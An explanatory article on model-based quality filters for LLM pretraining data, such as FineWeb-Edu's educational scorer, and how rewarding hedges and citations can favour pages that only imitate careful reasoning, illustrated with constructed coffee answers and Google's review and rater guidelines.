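# Web pages that imitate careful reasoning, and the training-data filters that reward them

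## What are quality scores for web pages, and why would anyone score hedges and citations?

A quality score for a web page is a number that a program gives to the page's text, usually to help decide whether the text belongs in a large language model's training data. Builders of training data now score billions of pages, and some discard nine-tenths of the text. Most scores reward what a page teaches, but a score can also reward how the page presents its claims, such as whether it admits doubt and names its sources. Rewarding presentation is riskier, because some pages contain hedges and citations without any careful work behind them, and some of the works they cite do not exist.

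A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text from the tokens before it. Its first stage of training uses a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, which comes mostly from the web. Few groups can afford to copy the web themselves, so many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been collecting pages since 2007. Its April 2024 crawl held 2.7 billion pages, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a long web article about one of the best-known corpora built from Common Crawl.

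Raw crawl text makes poor training data because much of it is menus, cookie notices, gibberish, or repeated pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that training on such text can harm a model, while overly strict filtering can leave too little to train on. They released FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Several of FineWeb's filters are crude rules. One discards any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, which removes many navigation menus.

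A rule like that can't separate a good explanation of photosynthesis from a bad one. A dataset builder needs some notion of quality to do that, and Hugging Face concedes that "high quality" is not a well-defined term and that people can't always recognize it by looking at a document. The FineWeb team judged quality indirectly, by training small models on different versions of the data and keeping whichever version produced better results on standard tests.

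### How the pipeline works

FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, is FineWeb after one more filter, and the recipe for that filter has since become the standard one.

Quality scoring begins with an annotator model, a language model that scores documents against a written rubric. Penedo and colleagues took 460,000 random pages from one crawl and gave each to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They prompted it to rate how useful the page would be for teaching at school level, with a justification of up to 100 words followed by a total from 0 to 5.

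Points are cumulative, and a page earns the first by containing some basic information on an educational topic, even if it is mixed with advertisements. It earns the second by touching on matters relevant to education, even if the treatment is superficial or disorganized. The third requires a coherent page that introduces ideas from a school curriculum, roughly as a basic tutorial would. The fourth requires something closer to a textbook chapter, with a clear, consistent style and little irrelevant material. The fifth is for outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow and contains detailed reasoning.

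No criterion asks whether the page is true or where its claims come from. Reasoning appears only in the description of the fifth point, two above the level that a page eventually needs. (The school-level focus was deliberate, by the way. The team did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.)

Running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole web would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes a corpus restricted to primary-school knowledge, puts the price of labelling all of FineWeb-Edu at about 46 million dollars, at the rates for Google's Gemini Flash. FineWeb itself is more than ten times larger. So the second step is to train a small, cheap classifier to imitate the annotator. An embedding model turns the text *x* of a page into a list of numbers *e(x)*, and a linear regression finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

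*s(x) = w · e(x) + b*

comes as close as possible to the score that Llama gave. The team fitted the regression on 410,000 of the labelled pages and kept the other 50,000 for checking. On those, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines two things: how many of the pages that the classifier passes ought to pass, and how many of the pages that ought to pass it catches. "Ought to pass" here means that Llama gave the page at least 3. The 82% is therefore a measure of agreement with Llama, and leaves open how far a teacher would agree with either of them.

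In the third step, the classifier scored all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips. In the last step, the team applied a threshold. They rounded each *s(x)* to a whole number and kept the pages with a 3 or higher, so a page needed a raw score of at least about 2.5. That left 1.3 trillion tokens.

The cut-off of 3 was a compromise. Hugging Face reports that stricter thresholds improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but hurt them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The company also released a looser, 5.4-trillion-token version with a threshold of 2. The gains at 3 were large enough to explain why other people copied the method. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, against 33% for the same model trained on the same number of tokens from plain FineWeb.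 On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% against 46%.

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) call this pipeline the dominant form of model-based filtering since 2024, and plenty of other work from 2026 supports this. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies FineWeb-Edu's prompt to 500,000 German pages, with a newer Llama as annotator and the same threshold of 3. Another German project, *From Data to Device* (2026), starts from 1.4 million scored pages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (October 2026) uses a faster re-implementation of the FineWeb-Edu classifier to study which parts of the web are worth crawling.

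People do change the rubric. For a medical corpus, *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) keeps the additive scale from 0 to 5 but scores usefulness to medical students and clinicians. *CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the single score with nine, including "Logicality" and "Reasoning". *CORTEX* (2026) includes causal reasoning and factual accuracy. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) also uses factual accuracy, as one of three dimensions for filtering 322 million scored rows of text, and keeps only rows above the median on all three. The 2024 rubric measured how useful a page would be in a classroom, while these newer ones partly measure how well the page is reasoned. They could easily be extended to score whether it gives evidence, admits uncertainty and treats opposing views fairly.

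### Why a builder might score hedges

An epistemic marker is a visible feature of a text that usually goes with careful reasoning, such as a caveat, a citation, a section on opposing views, or a hedge. A hedge is wording that lowers the stated confidence of a claim ("may", "the evidence suggests"). Linguists use "epistemic marker" only for wording, but they also include expressions of certainty such as "undoubtedly".

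Markers in training data matter because models seem to take their habits of expression from the text they train on. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted fifty marker phrases into trivia questions to see how they affected the answers. GPT-3 got 42% of one set of questions right when the prompt led into the answer with "I'm certain it's", and 56% when the lead-in was a phrase about needing to double-check. Over four sets of questions, hedged lead-ins averaged 47% and confident ones 40%, the reverse of what one would expect if the model treated confidence as a sign of knowledge.

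Zhou and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the training data. In a popular pretraining corpus, they found that uncertain wording is more common in answers on question-and-answer sites, while confident wording is more common in questions. So the model may have been continuing the text the way people on those sites do. This evidence is correlational, and the models are old by now (GPT-4 was the newest they tested).

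More recently, in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. For each question they retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, plus ten that only resembled talk about confidence, and estimated which had more influence on the stated probability. In OLMo2-13B, whose training data is public, the examples about confidence had more influence more often, by a ratio of 100 to 78. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the relevant examples did, by 142 to 100. The 13B result fits the worry that a model can learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, but the 7B result doesn't. To explain the difference, Xia and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that larger models are more sensitive to surface style.

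Pretraining text can change a model's behavior as well as its phrasing. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training text, cut the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 9%.

None of these experiments selected a corpus for its hedges and then checked whether the resulting model hedged in the right places, so the case for scoring hedges and citations is an inference. If a model picks up the manner of its training text, then training it on writers who say how they know something, and where they might be wrong, ought to produce a model that does the same. The easiest way to find such writers is to look for those markers in their text.

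The rubric that Idahl and colleagues published for propella-1 comes fairly close to doing this. Propella-1 is a family of small models that label a document on 18 properties. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, labelled about 500 million pages in about three and a half hours on 3,936 GPUs. Under "reasoning indicators", the top level goes to text that weighs multiple perspectives and draws its conclusions from evidence. As a shortcut, a text with at least five words like "because", "therefore" or "hence" per thousand tokens qualifies as at least "explanatory", the second-highest of five levels. Under "commercial bias", one criterion is whether the page mentions alternatives and drawbacks.

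The same rubric also tells annotators to mark down padding and keyword stuffing, and to distinguish a list of actions from an argument that links them. Hedging itself is not one of the 18 properties, but a builder could use them as a template for adding it, and would be just as tempted to score it by counting words.

### What the scorer has to go on

A count of hedges or citations is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality somebody wants. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Goodhart pressure is this tendency acting on a proxy. In formal versions of the law, the damage depends on how the proxy diverges from the wanted quality when people select for the proxy.

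Web publishers have had years of practice with such targets because search engines also score pages. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means writing and arranging pages so that search engines rank them higher. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* describes it more mildly, as helping search engines understand a site's content and helping users find the site and decide whether to visit. A training filter can go wrong even if no publisher has heard of it, because it selects from a web that publishers have already shaped for search engines.

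The score *s(x)* depends only on *x*, the text of the page. Suppose two people each write that a herbal supplement may help with sleep, though the trials so far have been small. One of them has read the trials. The other copied the sentence from a competitor's site because it sounded responsible. If their pages are worded identically, they get the same score. A filter could even score the second writer's page higher for its style alone, a possibility that *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tests for Wikipedia-like prose.

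A larger annotator or a better rubric helps only up to a point. A capable model can notice that a page contradicts itself or gets a well-known fact wrong, and rubrics that include factual accuracy presumably catch some of these errors. But a model that sees only the page can check an obscure claim only against what it retained from training. The small classifier may not receive the whole page. The classifiers in *Repetition over Diversity* cut each document off at 1,024 tokens, so they never see a list of references at the end of a long article. When they do see a reference, it is just a name, a title and a year. Somebody would have to look up the work to find out whether it exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

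## How does a page that imitates careful reasoning differ from a careful one?

On a careful page, epistemic markers such as hedges and caveats depend on the evidence. The writer sounds less sure where the studies are weaker, and she adds a caveat because she knows of a case in which her advice fails. On a page that imitates careful reasoning, the wording would be much the same whatever the evidence showed. This is surface mimicry, in which a text has epistemic markers without the reasoning or evidence they normally indicate, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

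The two answers below address whether coffee dehydrates you. Both are made-up examples, but the studies they cite are real. Each has three hedges, two caveats, one opposing view and two citations.

The careful answer (constructed):

> Coffee in ordinary amounts does not dehydrate men who drink it every day. Killer, Blannin and Jeukendrup (2014), in *No Evidence of Dehydration with Moderate Daily Coffee Intake*, gave 50 of them four mugs of coffee a day for three days and, on another occasion, four mugs of water, and found no difference in urine volume or total body water. The study left out women, who may respond differently. A much larger dose can increase urine output, though. People who say that coffee makes you lose water can cite *Coffee with High but Not Low Caffeine Content*, by Seal, Bardis and colleagues (2017), whose ten volunteers passed 613 mL of urine in the three hours after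 one very strong coffee, against 356 mL after water. That coffee contained 537 mg of caffeine on average, as much as three to six ordinary cups, so the finding probably matters little for a single cup at breakfast but might matter to someone who drinks several strong coffees at once.

The hollow answer (constructed):

> Coffee may affect your hydration levels. Fluid balance is essential to life, as Killer and colleagues point out, and Seal and colleagues found that coffee increases the amount of urine you produce. It is important to remember that everyone's body is different. Many other factors play a role in hydration too. On the other hand, some people believe that coffee does not cause dehydration at all, and they could be right. Drinking it in moderation is probably the best approach.

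A program that counted markers would find eight in each answer. If it counted them per thousand words, it would score the hollow answer higher, because that answer is less than half as long.

### Four tests

Writers should hedge more when the evidence is weaker. The careful answer doesn't hedge its claim about men who drink coffee every day, because a controlled trial supports it. It uses "may" when it goes beyond the trial's data, since Killer and colleagues studied only men. There is some reason to suspect that women respond differently, as Seal and colleagues mention an analysis in which caffeine's effect on urine output was six times as large in women. The hollow answer first uses "may" for a claim that nobody would dispute, but doesn't hedge the claim that coffee increases urine, which is the one that needed it.

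A reader learns something from a hedge only if the writer hedges weak claims more often than strong ones. Suppose one writer hedges 80% of her weakly supported claims and 10% of her well-supported ones. When she hedges, the odds that the claim is weak go up by a factor of eight. If another writer hedges 80% of both, his hedges don't change the odds, and a reader could delete them all without losing any information.

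But scholars also hedge for reasons other than reporting the evidence. The linguist Ken Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, describes three functions of hedges in research articles. They state how certain a claim is, protect the writer's reputation if the claim turns out to be wrong, and show respect to readers, whose agreement the writer needs. Only the first has to follow the evidence closely. One sociologist told Hyland that he was "building a façade of authority" and wanted to stand behind his words even when uncertain, so he would fail the test by hedging too little, the opposite of how most web pages fail it.

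Hyland's counts also show that the number of hedges is a poor measure of how careful a text is. In 56 articles from eight disciplines, he found an average of 14.6 hedges per thousand words, with 20.0 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. He attributes the gap to the kinds of problem each field works on and how much its readers already share, and does not suggest that marketing scholars are more careful than engineers. In a comparison within three disciplines, hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks, because textbooks mostly present what the field already accepts. A filter that simply rewarded hedges would therefore disadvantage the textbook-like pages that FineWeb-Edu's rubric favours.

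He also warns that assigning a function to any single hedge is risky. The test works better on a whole page, and better still on many pages from the same writer.

A useful caveat names a condition that would change the conclusion. Dose is one such condition. When Seal and colleagues gave the same ten people coffee with 269 mg of caffeine instead of 537 mg, the participants passed 316 mL of urine, no more than after water. The phrase "who drink it every day" also names a condition, although it doesn't look like a caveat. Killer and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which coffee drinkers gave up coffee for five days and then had six cups. Their urine output rose by 41% and their total body water fell by 2.7%. "Everyone's body is different" names no condition. It would be just as true on a page about headaches, and it doesn't tell readers whether the advice applies to them.

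A writer should state the opposing view as the people who hold it would, then weigh it against the other evidence. "Some people believe that coffee does not cause dehydration at all" gives no reason for the belief, and "they could be right" doesn't weigh the evidence. The careful answer describes the other side's best experiment and explains when it applies. Killer and colleagues go further in their paper. Its title includes the phrase "no evidence of dehydration", but its introduction has a table of 13 earlier studies, seven of which found that caffeine increased urine output, at least temporarily. They then note that the increases tend to occur at higher doses, in people who are not used to caffeine.

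In *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) asked scientists to report anything that might make their own results invalid and to include the facts that disagree with a theory as well as those that agree.

A citation can fail because the work does not exist, does not support the claim, or does not bear on the point. A citation to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference, and a program can often catch one by searching a catalogue. All four citations in the coffee passages pass that check. A citation to a real work that does not say what the writer cites it for is an unsupported citation. The hollow answer's citation of Seal and colleagues is one, because they found an increase only at the higher dose, as their title makes clear. Its other citation, to Killer and colleagues, does not bear on the point.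 The first line of their introduction does say that fluid balance is essential to life, but the question was not about that. The hollow answer omits their finding, which answers the question.

Careful people get citations slightly wrong too. *Common questions and misconceptions about caffeine supplementation*, a review article, credits a 2003 review by Maughan and Griffin with the conclusion that 300 mg of caffeine or more increases urine output in people who have gone days or weeks without it. Seal and colleagues credit the same review with a threshold of 250 mg and don't mention abstaining. Both could be fair summaries if the review gives a range, but checking requires opening it. The careful coffee answer is open to criticism too, because it reports a trial of 50 men, while the caption of the paper's chart of total body water gives a sample of 25.

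### Mistakes, lies and mimicry

Three writers might produce the same bad sentence in the hollow answer, that Seal and colleagues found that coffee increases urine, for different reasons. One might read the paper and confuse the two doses, which is an honest mistake. Another might sell a rival drink, understand the paper and leave out the dose to deceive readers, and most people would call that sentence a lie. A third might need a citation, see "coffee" and "fluid" in the title and read no further.

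The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* is about the third writer. It retells a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein visiting a friend, Fania Pascal, in a nursing home after she had her tonsils out. She told him she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied with disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt concedes that this was absurdly intolerant of Wittgenstein, if it happened that way, but thinks it picks out a real fault. On this reading of her remark, Pascal was "not even trying" to get it right, which is different from getting a fact wrong through carelessness.

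For Frankfurt, this indifference to how things are is the essence of bullshit. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, since he must think he knows it to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, which may well be true. The bullshitter misrepresents "what he is up to" by passing himself off as someone who is trying to report the facts. An empty citation fits this account well. Readers take a citation as a sign that the writer looked something up, so an empty one misleads them about what the writer did, even if the sentence it is attached to is correct.

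Frankfurt also argues that bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't know about. A freelancer with forty health articles due this month is in that position, even if she is honest about everything else. Carefully polished writing can be bullshit too. Frankfurt counts advertising and public relations, where skilled people work hard to get every word right, among the clearest examples.

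Feynman's account differs from Frankfurt's on intention. In his story, South Sea islanders had seen planes land with cargo during the war and wanted them to come back. They made runways lined with fires, and a hut for a man with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. Feynman says "the form is perfect", but no planes land. He gave the name "cargo cult science" to research that follows the outward forms of science but lacks the honesty that makes them work.

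The man in the hut in Feynman's cargo cult story sincerely expects a plane, but Frankfurt's bullshitter is hiding the fact that he doesn't care whether what he says is true. The term "surface mimicry" has to cover both, because many people who write "pros and cons" sections do so in good faith, having noticed that respectable articles have them. Feynman saw this sort of good-faith error as self-deception, and his first principle was that "you must not fool yourself".

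The distinction becomes harder to apply when a language model writes the page. *The Polite Liar* is one of several works that use Frankfurt's term for such text; *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the model as a "politeness engine" that reproduces the surface of sincerity. Other people object that a model has no beliefs or aims, and so has no enterprise to misrepresent. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, get around this by treating the probability that a model gives to a statement as its belief, and they turn Frankfurt's idea into a number:

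*BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false, and *r* is the correlation between the two over many statements. If *r* is close to +1, the model claims what it believes, and any falsehoods are honest mistakes. If *r* is close to −1, it regularly claims the opposite of what it believes, which is lying. In both cases the index, *BI*, is close to 0. It approaches 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs, so it separates indifference from lying, as Frankfurt does.

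This separates the three neatly, but it doesn't help much with a finished web page, because the index requires the model's probabilities and a filter has only the text. The formula also has no value of *y* for "may". Human readers aren't an easy alternative. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify forms of bullshit such as empty rhetoric and weasel words (vague phrases like "many experts say"), their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

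The writer's state of mind mostly doesn't matter when judging a page. The four tests compare the markers with the evidence, so they give the same result for the seller of the rival drink and the hurried freelancer.

### Hard cases

Some legally required disclaimers should earn a page neither credit nor penalty. An investment fund that advertises its returns, for example, must add that past performance does not guarantee future results. The same sentence appears under good funds and bad ones, so it gives no information about this fund and can look like imitated caution. But few readers take it as a sign that the fund's managers have thought hard about what could go wrong, so calling it mimicry would be unfair. A warning not to combine a medicine with alcohol does deserve credit, even if a regulator dictated the wording, because it names a condition that changes the advice.

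A template layout isn't strong evidence of whether a page is careful. Research papers follow a template too. Killer and colleagues use the usual introduction, methods, results and discussion, with their study's limitations near the end. But the limitations are specific. They say that a hospital-style ward would have given them tighter control, and that they had no decaffeinated coffee for comparison. A "pros and cons" page about heat pumps can be equally good if it fills those headings with facts about heat pumps.

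People's overall impressions are a poor guide to the difference. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts what makes text "slop", a popular word for low-quality machine writing. Nine mentioned irrelevance and two mentioned templates. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to questions, some written by people and some by machines. They hardly agreed on which texts were slop (pairwise agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is chance). They agreed much more on which passages in the news articles were problems, with 64% to 80% overlap. This suggests that judging a particular passage is easier than saying whether a whole page feels hollow.

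An expert who cites nothing can't fail the citation test. Feynman's address, for example, has no reference list. It describes a 1937 experiment by "a man named Young", who tried to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had last been. Young painted the doors to match, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He found that they were going by the sound of the floor, and he prevented this by setting the corridor in sand.

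Feynman's address gives a surname, a date and a clear account of the method for Young's rat experiment, which is more than many footnotes provide. Feynman also admits that he doesn't remember the details of another experiment, which is a usefully specific hedge. Surface mimicry requires a marker without the knowledge to support it, whereas the address shows plenty of knowledge and has few markers. A filter that rewards citations would still mark it down. Feynman himself was complaining about missing citations, because later researchers kept running rats without ever referring to Young. None of the four tests would catch that omission, since they only examine the markers that are on the page.

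Machine-written text can be accurate, with hedges and citations that hold up. Frankfurt might still be suspicious of it, since he says the fault in a counterfeit is how it was made, not what it is like, so an exact copy is still a counterfeit. But a reader who has checked every hedge and citation and found the evidence behind them has no reason to reject the page because a machine wrote it. Most readers won't check them all, though, and one good page may be luck. A process that hedges at a fixed rate, whatever the evidence, will still put some hedges in the right places. A sample of a few hundred pages from the same source would show whether its hedges are well placed more often than by chance.

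In false balance, the marker of careful reasoning itself misleads readers. A page might give 500 words to each side of the question of whether astronauts landed on the Moon. If it states the sceptics' view just as they would, it passes the first half of the test for opposing views. It fails the second half, because equal space with no verdict suggests that the evidence is about equal. The page would be better without the section, or with a different kind of section. Hyland quotes a biology textbook that reports an old explanation of why some fungi fruit later than others, which was that larger fruiting bodies take longer to prepare. The textbook's author then says flatly that "we now know" otherwise, and that one genus has taken over by suppressing most of the others. This states the old view fairly in a sentence or two without suggesting that the question is still open.

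### Does any of this matter if the page is accurate?

Someone could object that a scorer should check the claims and ignore the markers. On this view, people read to find out what is true, and a model needs true text to learn from. If the claims are correct, it makes no difference whether the writer was careful, and if they are wrong, caveats won't help. Frankfurt's remark that a fake need not be inferior to the real thing could even support the objection.

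The hollow coffee answer is a problem for this view because it is nearly all accurate. Coffee may affect your hydration levels, bodies do differ, and some people do believe that coffee isn't dehydrating. Without the clause about Seal and colleagues, it would be hard to find an error in the passage, yet it still wouldn't answer the question. A scorer that only looked for false statements would pass it. Worse, such a scorer would encourage more answers like it, because adding "may" to a claim is the easiest way to keep it from being false.

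True statements can also mislead. Feynman's example is an advertisement claiming that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. That was true, but no oil soaks through food at the right temperature, and all oils, including Wesson, do at another. The advertisement implied that the brand was special. Checking the claim would not reveal the problem, which was the missing caveat.

Markers are also partly claims themselves, which the objection overlooks. A writer who uses "probably" is making a claim about the strength of the evidence, and one who writes "Seal and colleagues found" is making a claim about what is in a paper. Either can be wrong. If accuracy includes getting these right, the accuracy-only scorer still has to run at least the hedge and citation tests. That matters most for claims the scorer can't check directly, where a reader has to rely on the writer's account of how well supported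 they are.

Still, the objection is right that markers deserve no credit just for being there. An answer could consist of two sentences: "Four mugs of coffee a day won't dehydrate a man who is used to it. Five hundred milligrams of caffeine in one go will make him urinate more for a few hours." It would contain no hedge, citation or opposing view, but it would leave a reader better informed about coffee than the hollow answer does with its eight markers.

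## How did search engines come to reward these markers, and what did publishers do?

Search engine companies try to rank careful pages above careless ones, and Google has published long descriptions of how to recognize a careful page. Publishers who depend on search traffic read these closely. Some did the work Google described, but others produced only its visible results, which is much quicker, since anyone can write a "pros and cons" table in a few minutes but testing ten vacuum cleaners takes weeks. Journalists and rival publishers have documented individual cases, but it is less clear how much Google's ranking rewarded the practice.

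### What Google asks for

Google's page *Write high quality reviews* makes 14 recommendations to people who publish reviews. Reviewers should discuss a product's benefits and drawbacks, share measurements of its performance, and provide visuals, audio or links as evidence that they have used it. They should link to other useful resources. If they call a product the best, they should explain why, with first-hand evidence.

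The advice is hard to fault as a whole. The benefits and drawbacks are supposed to come from the reviewer's "own original research", and Google puts quality and originality ahead of length. But several of the items have a visible part, such as the list of drawbacks, that a writer can keep after dropping the work. (None of the 14 items asks for hedges, and the links are there to help readers decide, which is not quite the same as supporting a claim.)

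Google also works with more than 10,000 people, called raters, who judge the quality of search results, according to Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*. Their public handbook grew from 170 pages to 181 in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025).

Under the September 2025 edition of Google's *General Guidelines*, raters place each page on a scale from Lowest to Highest. One of the main considerations is E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means first-hand experience, and Google asks raters whether they would trust a product review more from someone who has used the product or from someone who hasn't. Expertise means having the necessary knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being known as a go-to source. Trust, the most important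 of the four, is how accurate, honest, safe and reliable a page is. A financial scam is untrustworthy even if the person running it is a recognized expert in scams.

Google sets higher standards for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and personal finance. Informational pages on these topics must be accurate and agree with well-established expert consensus.

Raters can draw on what a site says about itself, what others say about it, and what is visible on the page. The publisher controls what the site says about itself and most of what is visible on the page. Google treats a site's account of itself as only a starting point and requires raters to research the site's reputation elsewhere for every page they rate.

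The third document, Google's spam policy, defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Its examples include using generative AI to make many pages without adding value, rewriting scraped text with synonyms, and stitching together passages from other sites. The definition covers content "no matter how it's created", so a company that pays people to write such pages can also break the rule. Google announced the policy in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), along with policies on expired domains and on misuse of an established site's reputation.

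Google also tells raters to give a page the Lowest rating if almost all of its content paraphrases other sources with little effort or added value, even when the page credits those sources.

### Do the raters' scores affect ranking?

Google says that its raters' ratings don't directly affect rankings. It tells raters that no single rating can move a page up or down, since people could never rate every page on the web. Google uses the ratings to measure how well search is working and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results. In one kind of test, a rater compares two sets of results side by side, one of them from the current version of Google's search engine. In May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable quoted John Mueller of Google as saying that the guidelines for raters are "not a guide for search ranking".

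Raters can still affect rankings indirectly. Suppose engineers test a new version of the ranking program that happens to favour pages with an author biography. If raters prefer its results, Google has a reason to adopt it. If it does, pages with biographies move up, although Google never used a rater's score to place any of them, and the program may be unable to distinguish true biographies from invented ones. Raters could catch some of the invented ones, but Google tells them to spend only a few minutes examining a page's main content and to research doubtful claims as far as the task time allows.

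The connection is more explicit for reviews. Google began a series of ranking updates for product reviews in 2021. According to Social Media Today, one of them was meant to favour, among other things, details such as benefits or drawbacks, signs that the writer had used the product, information that the manufacturer doesn't provide, and comparisons with similar products. That list is close to a summary of Google's advice to reviewers, so Google did intend to reward features that publishers could see and copy. Google has not explained how it detects them, and outsiders can't tell whether a "Cons" heading helps a page by itself.

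### What publishers did

SEO agencies turned the guidance into checklists. SUSO Digital recommends that a page of product recommendations describe its selection method and include a comparison table with pros and cons. For health and finance pages, Digital Thrive's *A Quick Guide to Understanding Google's Quality Rater Guidelines* recommends using peer-reviewed sources, being open about limitations, and acknowledging that medical content can't always replace professional advice. Shepard's *Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* (2026) gives site owners a scorecard based on the handbook and his experience as a rater.

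An honest publisher could follow all of this and end up with a better site. But SUSO Digital also mentions "reverse engineering" the pages that have won and lost in search results, which can spread a feature even if Google ignores it. If the top three pages about air fryers have a box headed "How we chose", the fourth publisher will probably add one, whether or not the box helped those pages rank.

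The reviewers themselves can be part of the imitation. In November 2023, the technology site Futurism published Maggie Harrison's *Sports Illustrated Published Articles by Fake, AI-Generated Writers*, which reported that the magazine's website had run product reviews by people who did not seem to exist. The biography of one reviewer, Drew Ortiz, described a life spent largely outdoors, and his portrait was for sale on a website that sells AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said that the articles came from a contractor, AdVon Commerce, and ended the partnership. It said AdVon had given assurances that people wrote and edited the articles, in some cases under pen names. Futurism's unnamed sources said that some of the text was also machine-written. Either way, biographies like Ortiz's present made-up first-hand experience of the kind that Google wants raters to value.

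False claims of testing are harder to expose. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, argued in *How Google Is Killing Independent Sites Like Ours* (2024) that large media companies were outranking it with lists of "best" products that showed little sign of real tests. It said most of what the lists lacked was evidence that Google's own advice calls for, such as measurements and original photographs. HouseFresh competes with these companies for readers and had lost search traffic, so it was not a neutral observer. It also had to infer a lack of testing from missing evidence. A page without measurements gives readers no reason to believe a product was tested, but an editor might have tested it and left out the numbers.

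Health sites often put a "medically reviewed" badge on an article, usually with a clinician's name and photograph. The badge corresponds to something Google values, since Google gives content from doctors, produced by a medical institution, as an example of expertise. A reader can look up whether the clinician exists and has a licence, but the badge doesn't show how long she spent on the article or whether the publisher made the changes she asked for.

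A line like this can mean little. In February 2023, Futurism examined an AI-generated article about low testosterone in *Men's Journal*, another Arena Group title. The article had academic-looking citations and a note saying that the editorial team had reviewed and fact-checked it, though the note didn't mention doctors. Bradley Anawalt, chief of medicine at the University of Washington Medical Center, read the article for Futurism and found 18 errors. This case doesn't show how often medical review is empty, and some sites surely take it seriously.

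### Google's rules against faked expertise

By September 2025, the handbook covered most of these practices by name. Google tells raters to give the Lowest rating for AI-generated content under a made-up author profile, for a false claim to be a medical professional, and for a false claim that a recommended product was independently tested. If a site only exaggerates its expertise, the rating is Low. Google tells raters to judge by the content itself, reputation research and verifiable credentials, "not just website or content creator claims".

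In one of the handbook's examples, Google gives its Lowest rating to a parenting site's article about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site warns in its terms of use that some articles may be partly AI-generated and may contain errors, and that readers should verify the content and consult professionals. Those warnings might count as responsible caution on another site, but these terms also describe the articles as only a proof of concept for AI enthusiasts, not meant for the general public, while the page itself promises parents the information they need to make decisions.

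The rules on fake authors and invented tests are in the handbook, whose ratings can't demote a page. Google does warn that sites which break its spam policies may rank lower or disappear from results. But its examples of scaled content abuse are about mass production, and a single well-made page by an invented reviewer doesn't obviously fit any of them, though Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam it detects. The policy on site reputation comes closer to the *Sports Illustrated* case, because it covers third-party content that a site hosts mainly to benefit from the site's standing in search.

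Google has enforced at least some of its new spam policies. When they took effect, Practical Ecommerce reported widespread manual penalties against sites with excessive AI-generated and low-grade content.

### What a year of product searches showed

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) give a wider view than single cases can, although their data is now dated. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on results from Google. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses a simple word-matching formula on a collection of 200 million popular pages.

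They looked in particular at affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks or buys. Such links appeared on 29% of the results from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo. The share was 18% for ChatNoir and only 2.35% in the collection of pages as a whole. (Their abstract claims that the majority of all search results use affiliate marketing, which is more than these percentages support. The introduction has a narrower version, about high-ranking product reviews.)

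Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, with a correlation of −0.99 between a result's position and the average number of links. Bevendorff and colleagues averaged over all the pages at each position, which removes nearly all the variation among individual pages, and they warn against drawing conclusions about any single page. On average, higher-ranked pages were also longer and had more headings relative to the amount of text.

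The two lead authors also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of the 45 in the Startpage results, they classed one as an authentic review site, 14 as magazines, seven as review farms (sites that mass-produce low-effort reviews) and four as spam. Several of their disagreements were about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm. They suggest that adding a low-quality review section to a magazine had become lucrative, which fits HouseFresh's complaint.

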